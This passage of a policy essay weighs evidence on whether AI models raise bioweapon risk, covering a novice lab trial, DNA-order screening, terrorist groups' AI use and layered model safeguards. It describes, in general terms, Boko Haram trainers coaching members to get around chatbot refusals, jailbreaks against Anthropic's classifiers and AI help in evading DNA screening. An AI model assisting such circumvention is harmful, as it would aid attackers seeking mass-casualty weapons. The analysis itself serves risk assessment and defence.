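The most direct evidence would come from laboratory trials. Suppose novices had three months to make a harmless virus, some using the best models with safeguards removed and others using only the internet. If the success rate with AI was less than 10 percentage points higher, AI would not have reached Righetti's laboratory threshold, and his 1.0% would not apply. If this happened with several generations of models, each scoring higher than the last on virology questions, those scores would be a poor guide to danger, and companies should stop treating them as a warning.

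A good record of attempts could count against the assumption that greater ability leads more people to try. If the number of serious attempts stayed flat for five years while capable models without effective safeguards were freely available, Righetti's doubling of *R* would look wrong. If people who used AI got no further than people with similar initial training who didn't, that would count against the claim that AI supplies the missing skill.

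Forecasters should say in advance what they expect to see. Williams recommends asking them more questions that can be answered soon, such as what share of companies that make DNA to order check their customers and orders. Someone who believes AI is raising the risk could predict how many novices will succeed in next year's trial, or how many people police will arrest for trying to make a pathogen with a model's help. Critics are right to complain about a forecaster whose predictions keep failing and who says each time that the danger will come with the next model.

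People who consider 1.5% far too high should also be able to name a trial result or a number of arrests that would change their minds, because another year without a catastrophe is almost as likely if they are wrong as if they are right.

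## Laboratory skill and materials

One explanation for the absence of AI-enabled epidemics is that would-be attackers lacked laboratory skill or materials, not advice. Someone with perfect instructions from a chatbot may still botch the experiment or fail to get the materials. Researchers can test whether laboratory skill is an obstacle, and the best test so far is a 153-participant laboratory trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025.

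### Why experiments fail in novices' hands

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. In a laboratory it starts with moving liquid between containers, because almost every step in biology involves liquid, as Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* points out. The volumes can be far smaller than a raindrop and the liquids are often clear, so a beginner may not notice adding too little or letting in bacteria. The mistake may not show up until days later, when any of a dozen steps could have caused it.

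Small errors also compound. If an experiment has 20 steps and a novice gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole experiment works about 12% of the time. At 95% per step it works about 36% of the time, so help that halves the error rate about triples the chance of success.

Some biologists think this barrier is overrated. Jia, Bostock and Mak estimate in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure and recognize common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years, but they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills. As evidence that these are easy to acquire, they cite the 7,500 students, some in high school, who compete each year to engineer biological systems. However, those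 students usually have teachers to correct them, which a lone attacker would lack.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that assessments of AI overrate written knowledge and underrate tacit knowledge and the work of fitting the stages of a weapons project together. Someone who can do each stage separately may still be unable to complete the whole project.

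### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests.

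Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks approximate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

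Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, as did five in the internet group. The table combines this result with the success rates for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
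| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells comes closest to significance, as chance alone would produce an advantage this large about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the AI group's advantage on that task was significant, with 80% succeeding compared with 63% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. More than half of the internet group also grew cells, which supports the argument that beginners can learn some basic skills quickly. Most people in both groups failed at assembling DNA and at producing the virus.

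The AI group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 stages, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed each stage except the last one, in DNA assembly. Using a statistical model that pools all the tasks, they estimate that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it still makes a small benefit more likely than none.

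### What nine successes can exclude

With only nine successes, one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better. The AI group was 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut a novice's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubled them. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

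But the trial can exclude very large effects. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%, far below the 27% that the median forecaster expected. A standard calculation from the same counts gives a difference between the groups of between 10 percentage points in favor of the internet group and 7 in favor of the AI group. Even a 7-point gain is below the 10-point gain that Righetti, who was also a senior author of the trial, sets as his laboratory threshold. That threshold concerns influenza, which is harder to make than the trial's virus, so the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of it. But the trial doesn't settle whether they did, because graduates with three months might have gained more than these students did in eight weeks.

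The way participants used the models may explain part of the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Over the weeks, people with AI lost confidence that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

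The trial's design made the work easier than an attacker's. Participants were given a laboratory and materials, the DNA task was simpler than a real one, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But the design also limited participants, who could not study at home and had only eight weeks, while an attacker might be willing to spend a year.

### What the experts misjudged

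The experts' main mistake was to overestimate beginners. Parry and colleagues report that the virologists, whose forecasts for the AI group were the least accurate, expected 30% of the internet group to succeed and thought AI would add only about ten percentage points. People who have done this work for years may have forgotten how hard it was to learn.

The results lowered the forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%, which makes sense because novices account for just part of that risk. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results, the estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The forecasters had also estimated the risk if a repeat with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and their median was 0.7%.

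### Whether the result still holds

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND challenged the idea that poor hands-on skill explained the failures. They reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before starting the bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 completed the task, which seemed to confirm that a lack of hands-on skill was the obstacle.

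But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used them. By the end, only 29 people were using pieces and a method that could have worked. Since 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

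These counts allow a rough estimate of how much correct advice would have helped. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had used the right pieces and method, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task. Of the 12 who actually completed it, four also completed the other two core tasks. If the same share of the 25 had done so, about eight people, or 11% of the group, would have completed all three. That is twice the actual figure but only about four percentage points above the internet group. The estimate may be too high, because people who chose the right pieces were probably also more careful at the bench, or too low, because newer models could also help with the cells and the virus.

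Other evidence suggests that models still plan such experiments badly. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether they can design a complete DNA assembly experiment, and the best system tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. Even with ten attempts at each of 50 protocol development tasks, it failed to solve 14. The failed plans typically looked complete and well reasoned. Only someone who already knew what the experiment required would have noticed the errors, so a novice would probably miss them. The Active Site task was simpler, so a 2026 model may be able to choose the right pieces from a short list yet be unable to plan a real project.

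The benefit of newer models is clearer in written and computer-based tasks. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, neither an OpenAI trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants nor a RAND exercise in planning attacks found a significant gain over using the internet. Later studies found gains, including the fourfold improvement in novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs also wrote significantly better protocols with AI than with the internet alone, though none of the protocols was fully workable.

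Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Reflection, which developed Beam, was in the early stages of running its own trial in November, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. In a 2026 post for the AI evaluation organization METR, Righetti proposed repeating the Active Site trial about every six months. The original trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and companies released four new frontier models while it was under way.

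Without waiting for another trial, Anthropic already treats several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as having crossed its novice threshold for known weapons, as MCNAIR noted in a review of the company's risk assessment. That is a reasonable precaution, but it does not replace observing novices as they work with those models. The 2025 result remains good evidence that the models of that summer did not turn beginners into virologists, but it is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which give better advice on the kind of problem where many participants went wrong.

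### Robots in place of hands

Automation could make a user's manual skill less important. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write programs for a robot that handles liquids. In three laboratory experiments, the robot assembled DNA using programs written by o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025. This automated both the measuring that beginners struggle with and the programming that would otherwise require an engineer.

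At AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a user describes an experiment in ordinary language, and AI agents plan it and operate the instruments. But Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. Such a laboratory reduces the skill its users need, but its owners still need considerable skill, and they can refuse suspicious requests.

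### Materials and DNA orders

An attacker also needs equipment and a pathogen, or the DNA to make one. In 2017, scientists rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people, from DNA they had ordered for about $100,000, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* This shows that a team of experts can make a virus without first getting a sample of it, but not that a novice could do the same.

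DNA suppliers can guard against misuse by comparing orders with databases of dangerous sequences and checking what customers want the DNA for. The software for comparing sequences is fairly good. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four programs on AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Two reliably recognized fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, which exceeds the standard in US guidelines. Upgrades improved the other two.

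AI may also help people get around screening. All the agents that Liu and colleagues tested did this better than the median human expert. But Transformer reports that when Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.6, no model could reliably design DNA that both escaped screening and worked in the laboratory.

US law is a weaker safeguard than the screening software. In February 2026, nobody in the United States was legally required to screen DNA orders. A 2023 order from President Biden would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but President Trump rescinded it. His administration then missed its deadline for a replacement that would have covered other buyers too. That February, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening mandatory, but in September Gounder still listed DNA screening among the gaps in US protection. Because screening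 depends on suppliers choosing to do it, it can explain only part of the absence of attacks.

An attacker who makes a weapon still has to release it effectively. Aum Shinrikyo had enough sarin to kill far more people on the Tokyo subway than it did, but David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, told Transformer that the cult never worked out where and how to release it. An AI model that plans well might have helped, which suggests that a lack of advice can sometimes limit an attack. Most tests focus on laboratory work, so less is known about how much AI could help with the rest of an attack.

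### Why bombs would come before epidemics

Simple explosives are physically much easier to make than biological weapons. A bomber doesn't have to keep anything alive, and amateurs have followed written instructions for decades. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They use his case to argue that experts also rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier to biological weapons. The case is a good reason not to assume that a determined person can't learn difficult laboratory work alone. But one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and skill in chemistry doesn't carry over directly to growing a virus.

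If physical work is the main obstacle, AI-assisted harm should appear first in cyberattacks, which require the least of it, then in simple explosives, then poisons, and last in contagious pathogens. The public record fits this order. AI-assisted hacking surged in 2026, two American bombers had consulted chatbots, the known poisoning cases each had a single intended victim, and nobody has linked an epidemic to AI.

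The fit only weakly supports the explanation, because hacking and bombing were already far more common than biological attacks, and the same order would appear if AI had made no difference to anyone's abilities. Evidence of where biological plots fail would be more informative. If skill is the obstacle, police should find people who have sound AI-written plans but whose cell cultures died. If the obstacle is instead a lack of advice, they should find people who had the skill and equipment but gave up for lack of a plan, and such people should become rarer as the models improve.

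## How many people want to, and what they choose

A lack of skill or materials can stop people who try to make a weapon, but it doesn't explain why so few try. David Manheim told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. His answer was that most people are "busy" and don't want to do it.

Better AI models could make deliberate epidemics much more likely if some people want to start one and can't, but they will make little difference if such epidemics are rare because almost nobody wants to.

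### What earlier attackers had and lacked

Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. The table also includes the chemical and nuclear efforts of two groups that sought biological weapons.

| Attackers | What they had | What they wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, Oregon, 1984 | A commune with its own medical laboratory | A low turnout among other voters in a local election | 751 people ill with salmonella, no deaths |
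| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1990s | Tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars, trained scientists | Mass death, in keeping with apocalyptic beliefs | An anthrax release that hurt nobody; a sarin attack on the Tokyo subway that killed at least 12 |
| Sender of the anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Expertise in anthrax and access to a secure laboratory, if the FBI identified the right man | Unclear | Five deaths |
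| Al-Qaeda, 1990s and early 2000s | Money, a haven in Afghanistan, contact with a Pakistani nuclear scientist | Mass death | No usable biological or nuclear weapon |

The Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru, contaminated restaurant salad bars. They had the skill to carry out a biological attack, but they wanted to keep people at home rather than kill them. Hardly anyone has copied them in four decades, which suggests that few people want to make strangers ill. But someone who wanted mass death would have had little reason to copy an attack that killed nobody.

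The anthrax letters required much more skill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched anthrax for the US government, had sent them alone. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Some of the letters advised their readers to take penicillin, so the sender may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible.

Aum came closest to combining skill with a wish for mass death. It used a harmless anthrax strain and released its sarin poorly, partly because it lacked knowledge, but it made these mistakes despite having scientists to consult. Better advice from an AI model might not have been enough.

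Al-Qaeda wanted nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but lacked the skill to make them. Before the September 11, 2001, attacks, Osama bin Laden told the Pakistani scientist Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood that he had material for a nuclear bomb, and Mahmood showed him a sketch of one. The claim was almost certainly false, and al-Qaeda had probably bought radioactive waste. The group also invested heavily in chemical and biological research without producing a weapon it could use in a serious attack.

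Its successors did little better. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the blasts killed the victims, not the gas. The Islamic State, which at one point ruled more people than live in New York City, made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but only at low concentrations.

These programs are good evidence that some groups want such weapons, but a group can want the weapon without wanting mass death. *Breaking taboos*, a study of insurgents, finds that for some groups, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are part of a larger strategy of spreading mass fear. A crude chlorine bomb can spread that fear even if the gas kills nobody.

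### Why terrorists use guns and trucks

In 2016 a man with no training from a terrorist group shot and killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. Jabbar's explosives failed to detonate in New Orleans, but he killed 14 people with a truck.

Skeptics among terrorism scholars think such choices are typical. They argue that terrorists favor cheap, reliable and familiar tools, and that a new technology has to pass three tests before terrorists will use it:

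- **Capability.** This covers what the technology can really do and what an attacker believes it can do. A chatbot can speed up research on a target, but it also makes things up, and the skeptics see little evidence of a workable path from a chatbot's answer to a new kind of weapon.
- **Availability.** An attacker has to be able to get the technology and use it easily and safely. Chatbots are cheap and simple, though only 13% of people in Chad were online in 2025, and a conversation can leave evidence for the police.
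- **Effect.** Terrorists care about physical damage and about the impression an attack makes. They have been quick to adopt new means of communication, from newspapers to social media, and much more conservative about weapons.

Chatbots pass these tests far more easily than pathogens do. Making a pathogen could take months and end in failure, and a contagious one could kill the attacker's own supporters. Skeptics should therefore expect terrorists to use chatbots widely, mostly to improve at the kinds of attack they already know. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly forecasts that the result will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

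The weakness of this argument is that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable tools partly because their abilities are limited. They use rifles because rifles are easy to use. If AI made a deadly pathogen as cheap and reliable as a rifle, the same theory would predict that some of them would switch.

In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke describe a precedent for terrorists' use of AI: the Islamic State built an armed drone program without a state sponsor. They divide terrorists' adoption of a technology into four phases: flawed experiments, improvements, a breakthrough, and a response from the authorities. If AI follows this pattern, clumsy early use is a poor guide to later use.

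Broekaert and Clarke also describe how the Islamic State's car bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. An AI model could preserve some of what these engineers knew, but not the practical skill they gained from building and testing the bombs.

Cyberattacks are better evidence that terrorists' choices don't depend only on difficulty. In 2009 President Obama warned that al-Qaeda and other groups had spoken of wanting to launch cyberattacks. Criminals have sold hacking tools and services for years, so a terrorist group could have bought what it couldn't build. Yet as of May 2026, nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization. Terrorists evidently preferred other methods. That may be because hacking rarely kills anyone, and if so, their restraint would not extend to pathogens.

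### Why criminals moved faster

Organized criminals took up generative AI sooner than terrorists did, and Wells uses this comparison to test explanations for the terrorists' delay. He doubts that cost, difficulty or countermeasures explain it. For countermeasures to be the reason, online platforms would have to be blocking terrorists' AI-generated propaganda while still struggling to stop the ordinary kind. He is also unconvinced that aging leaders or rigid hierarchies held terrorists back, because long-established, hierarchical criminal groups have adopted AI, although al-Qaeda has tended to put survival ahead of innovation.

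The remaining possible explanations are ideology and a lack of benefit. Wells thinks ideology may play a part, because criminals will usually use whatever works. But Broekaert and Clarke cite research that Salafi-jihadists, whose movement includes al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, generally treat technology as morally neutral, whoever developed it.

Ideology slowed some Islamic State supporters' use of AI a little but didn't stop it. Supporters argued about AI in 2024 after one circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. In later videos, supporters blurred the presenter's face, apparently to respect a religious ban on imitating living beings. In June 2025 the magazine of the group's Afghan branch called using AI a personal duty for every Muslim, then retracted the statement as a mistake. The magazine's practical advice included asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest-fashion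 business.

A lack of benefit is a more convincing explanation. AI makes fraud more profitable right away, while Wells suggests that terrorists in the worst-affected regions may have been doing well enough with their existing methods. He also notes that terrorists, like the public, were slow to adopt cryptocurrency, whereas chatbots have spread much faster.

Part of the difference may also arise because criminals outnumber terrorists. If there were a million fraudsters and 10,000 terrorists, and 1% of each group used AI, there would be 10,000 fraudsters using AI but only 100 terrorists. Observers might conclude that criminals had adopted AI faster, even though the rates were the same.

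### Skill and motive in the same person

A long record of restraint is reassuring only if the people who held back might have wanted to attack. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, Dario Amodei worries that powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", in a passage quoted by Transformer. If many such people had an easy way to kill millions, he writes, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Gizmodo quotes his fear that a "disturbed loner" would rise to "the capability level of the PhD virologist".

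Like Karnofsky's argument, this one depends on the same person rarely having both the necessary skill and a desire to kill, and there are good reasons to believe that. Becoming a virologist takes years of steady work, and by the end a person usually has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something wrong. People who want to kill strangers are less likely to get that far.

In a hypothetical population of 10 million, 10,000 people have the skill to cause an epidemic and 1,000 want to. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is one. If the motive is only a tenth as common among skilled people as in the whole population, the expected number is 0.1. If AI then gives the skill to one in a hundred of the people who have only the motive, about 10 more people will have both.

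| Expected number of people with both skill and motive | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and motive unrelated | 1 | 11 |
| Motive a tenth as common among the skilled | 0.1 | 10.1 |

With AI, the two populations are almost equally dangerous, but before AI the second was only a tenth as dangerous as the first. Its low rate of past harm would therefore be a poor guide to what happens once unskilled people gain the ability.

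The record of skilled people is only partly reassuring. American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer. At that rate, they would have awarded 250,000 in the 25 years since the anthrax letters. Those graduates would have held their degrees for an average of 12.5 years, or about three million person-years in total. No deadly biological attack by any of them is publicly known. By the rule of three, this rules out a rate above roughly one attack per million people a year. Righetti's estimate for such people is 0.3 attempts per million a year, which would predict about one attempt over the whole period. The record is therefore consistent with his estimate and with much lower ones.

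Righetti assumes that people who would gain the skill to engineer a virus from AI are much less likely to try than biology PhDs, while Amodei's argument suggests that motive may be more common among people who lack the skill. If all 981,000 people in Righetti's scenario who could engineer a virus with AI were as likely to try as his biology PhDs, there would be about 0.3 attempts a year. With one attempt in five causing an epidemic, the yearly risk would be about 6% instead of 1.0%.

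One reason to prefer Righetti's lower rates is that loners lack more than skill. Amodei's own description of the loner also mentions a lack of discipline. Someone who gets a procedure from a model still has to work on it for months without giving up or getting caught. Dexter Ingram, who led the US State Department's office for countering violent extremism, makes a similar point in *The Handler Was the App*, drawing on an analysis by CSIS. He writes that amateurs often fail because of stress, carelessness, a shortage of money or having nobody to trust, and that no chatbot fixes these problems.

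*AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from GovAI, considers whether AI could make plotters harder to detect as well as more skilled. A plotter who gets help from a model may not need to contact other people, any of whom could be an informant. This would help a loner more than an organization like Aum, which already had its own experts.

It is unclear whether people who now commit mass shootings would want a pathogen. A gunman can choose his victims, see the result and become famous within hours. Someone who starts an epidemic might wait months for an uncertain result, and the public might never learn that it was deliberate. If most would-be killers want what a shooting gives them, access to a virologist's skill will tempt few of them.

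Investigators could test Amodei's argument by looking at who gets caught. If he is right, they should begin to find people with no scientific training who have got unusually far with an advanced weapon, and more of them as models improve. If AI mainly helps people who already have the skill, the suspects should still be trained scientists.

Chat logs could also show what violent people want when they can ask about anything. Police could collect the logs of people who went on to attack someone, or who were clearly preparing to, and count how many asked about spreading disease before they settled on a gun or a knife. If almost none did, few of them were interested in disease. If many asked and gave up after a refusal or a discouraging answer, difficulty would explain more of the lack of attacks using disease. The count should include logs from models with weak safeguards, because someone who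 expects a refusal may never ask.

### Boko Haram's AI units

In July 2026 the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich published a field study that challenged the idea of slow AI adoption. She studied Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of its two rival factions, one of which belongs to the Islamic State. Former members rarely discuss their use of AI with outsiders. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich attributes her access to almost a decade of work on the group.

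Former members said both factions had set up specialist AI units. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they passed questions up to commanders or to the units. The units consulted chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek and sent back the answers. The questions covered explosives, captured weapons, tactics and what had gone wrong in earlier attacks. The units managed paid subscriptions with help from contacts abroad.

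*Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that foreign operatives linked to the Islamic State taught commanders to use AI chatbots, including how to get around refusals. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. A former commander recalled trainers coaching dozens of people in front of a big screen in 2023 or 2024. Members described using AI throughout 2024 and as late as mid-2025.

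Much of this activity was therefore under way before Wells called terrorists' adoption "ad hoc and experimental" in September 2025. He was working from public cases, and this one was not yet public. The case also counts against his suggestion that groups in the worst-affected regions saw little need to change. Broekaert and Clarke find that innovation in the Islamic State often starts with supporters and gets official approval later, but in Nigeria operatives were training commanders months or more before the Afghan branch's magazine advised its readers to use AI.

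Fighters had been dying in the trenches around military bases, so one faction asked a chatbot how to copy a motorcycle jump from a film. Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Ingram writes that the fighters then took the base. A former fighter told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" but "AI gives you accuracy", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). But the eighteen men died through trial and error even with the chatbot's advice.

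The study's evidence on Boko Haram's use of AI is testimony, without chat logs or forensic tests. The study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's attacks, or claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. Former members said AI had helped them make more powerful bombs, but they may have given it credit for improvements that came from practice. One fighter said that after 60 of 200 men died in an attack, the group learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20, though a commander might have reached the same conclusion without AI.

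Juelich's 57 interviews were with 27 witnesses, most of them interviewed more than once. Some may have described the same training sessions. They all came from one movement, so they can't show how common AI units are elsewhere. Published accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner dates them to 2025 and 2026. The later dates seem more likely, since Chow also reports that the interviews took place over the year before publication.

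The main finding is still credible. Members of two rival factions, trained through different contacts, both described specialist units and controlled access, and they would have had little reason to agree on a false story. The study is strong evidence that an armed group organized itself around chatbots, but only weak evidence of how much the chatbots helped.

### Desire or ability

Boko Haram had trained operators, paid AI accounts and ways around some safeguards, and it used AI for help with bombs, tactics and motorcycles. This matches the skeptics' prediction that attackers would use a cheap new tool for familiar kinds of attack. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that AI served the group as an "operational assistant", and she thinks the focus on catastrophic scenarios distracts from this kind of use.

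But she doesn't conclude that the group would refuse a deadlier weapon. Some former members told her it had considered mass-casualty weapons, and some were open to them. The models the group used in 2024 and early 2025 also came before the ones that their developers thought might help a novice make a biological weapon. Boko Haram's restraint may therefore reflect its preferences, the limits of those models, or both.

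Most people, including most trained biologists and most terrorists, have probably not attempted a biological attack because they don't want to. The biologists could have tried and didn't, and most terrorists have shown little interest in any weapon more advanced than a bomb. Better models will do little to change that. This lack of desire is the best explanation for why attempts are so rare, and a good reason not to expect a wave of epidemics as soon as models become capable.

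Aum, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, by contrast, wanted weapons of this kind, spent money and years on them, and got poor results. Their main constraint was a lack of ability, which better models could remove. Three organizations in about 35 years is a small number, but a single success could kill more people than all the attacks in this history combined.

The loners Amodei worries about are the hardest to judge, because people who have never had the ability have never had to decide whether to use it. Boko Haram, by contrast, considered mass-casualty weapons, and researchers can still ask its former members why it didn't go ahead. If its leaders thought such weapons were wrong or useless, better models would matter less. If they thought the weapons were too hard to make, a more capable chatbot could change their minds.

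## Safeguards, open models and access

An attacker who wants a mass-casualty weapon and can do the laboratory work still needs a model that will help, and since 2025 AI companies have tried to stop their models from helping. The warnings may therefore have been right, and there may have been no catastrophe because people acted on them. Amodei's 2023 forecast is consistent with this explanation, since it described what AI would make possible without guardrails.

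If precautions explain the absence of a catastrophe, they are mostly the companies' own rather than the US government's. The government has not required DNA suppliers to screen their orders. The White House's framework for reviewing new models' hacking risk is voluntary and reportedly doesn't yet cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

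### What each layer is for

The table draws on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and its later threat-intelligence report.

| Layer | What it is meant to stop | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Open requests for help with a weapon | People can find ways around them online |
| Classifiers | Detailed help with known weapons, even if the model would give it | They can't tell what a skilled user intends |
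| Monitoring | Misuse that gets past refusals and classifiers | The company can't see every conversation |
| Bans | Further misuse by people the company has caught | Users return with new accounts |
| Vetted access | Strangers using the most dangerous abilities | An approved user may be dishonest or let a password leak |
| Security of the model's files | Theft of a copy that thieves could run without safeguards | Insiders and state-backed hackers |

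Refusals alone are a weak safeguard because most current models have well-known jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer questions it should refuse. Anthropic added classifiers in May 2025 to address this. It assumes that making a biological weapon takes months and that a non-expert would have to ask dozens of questions over several weeks. A jailbreak that works only briefly or makes the answers worse would therefore be of little use. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across the whole subject, and an average of more than 100 hackers a month have taken part.

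Anthropic had expected effective, publicly known jailbreaks for its classifiers to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At that rate, someone who needed help on 30 separate days would need 150 to 300 days to get it, which would slow an attacker but not stop a patient one. Anthropic learned of no such public jailbreak between May 2025 and February 2026. But hackers and testers found some privately, and the company took longer to fix them than it had hoped. Its contractors also searched criminal markets for jailbreaks and found none, but Anthropic acknowledges they may have failed to get into the places where people trade them.

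Refusals and monitoring are much stronger together than separately. Meta claims that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). If every request had an independent 2% chance of getting an answer, someone who asked 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. But they would need about 1,500 requests to get 30 answers, which would give a company that monitors its service many opportunities to notice and ban them.

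Vetted access lets people with a good reason ask dangerous questions. In February, one large life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users from Anthropic's classifiers, and a few hundred other users had exemptions. People with US security clearances could use a separate government version. Anthropic thinks an attacker is unlikely to exploit these exemptions. However, vetting works less well against insiders. Bruce Ivins, the government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, might well have passed the vetting.

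### Signs that the safeguards work

The best evidence on how well safeguards work comes from users who ran into them and turned to other models. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's September report did all the work on the company's weakest models, and the platform that served the chikungunya researchers began sending blocked requests to a competitor's model. These people were skilled and had weeks to work, which suggests that the classifiers were hard to get past. But a block by one company has limits, since the platform's users could still ask another company's model.

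In its report, Anthropic describes no misuse of its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, except for one case of illicit distillation, in which a company covertly trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 to the general public, so the lack of reported misuse of those two models is better evidence for restricting access than for filtering users' requests.

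SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. The model scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, better than every human expert who had taken it. Three experienced biologists then questioned the model for about 22 hours in total. It consistently recognized high-risk requests and withheld practical details, even though OpenAI had turned off its separate biology filter for the test. The biologists thought that withholding these details would probably limit the help a novice could get, but that an expert might still benefit from the model's general advice. Some refusals contained part of the answer. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could defeat the safeguards.

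Experts expect safeguards to make a large difference. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to estimate the yearly risk of a deadly human-caused epidemic. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, but to only 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase.

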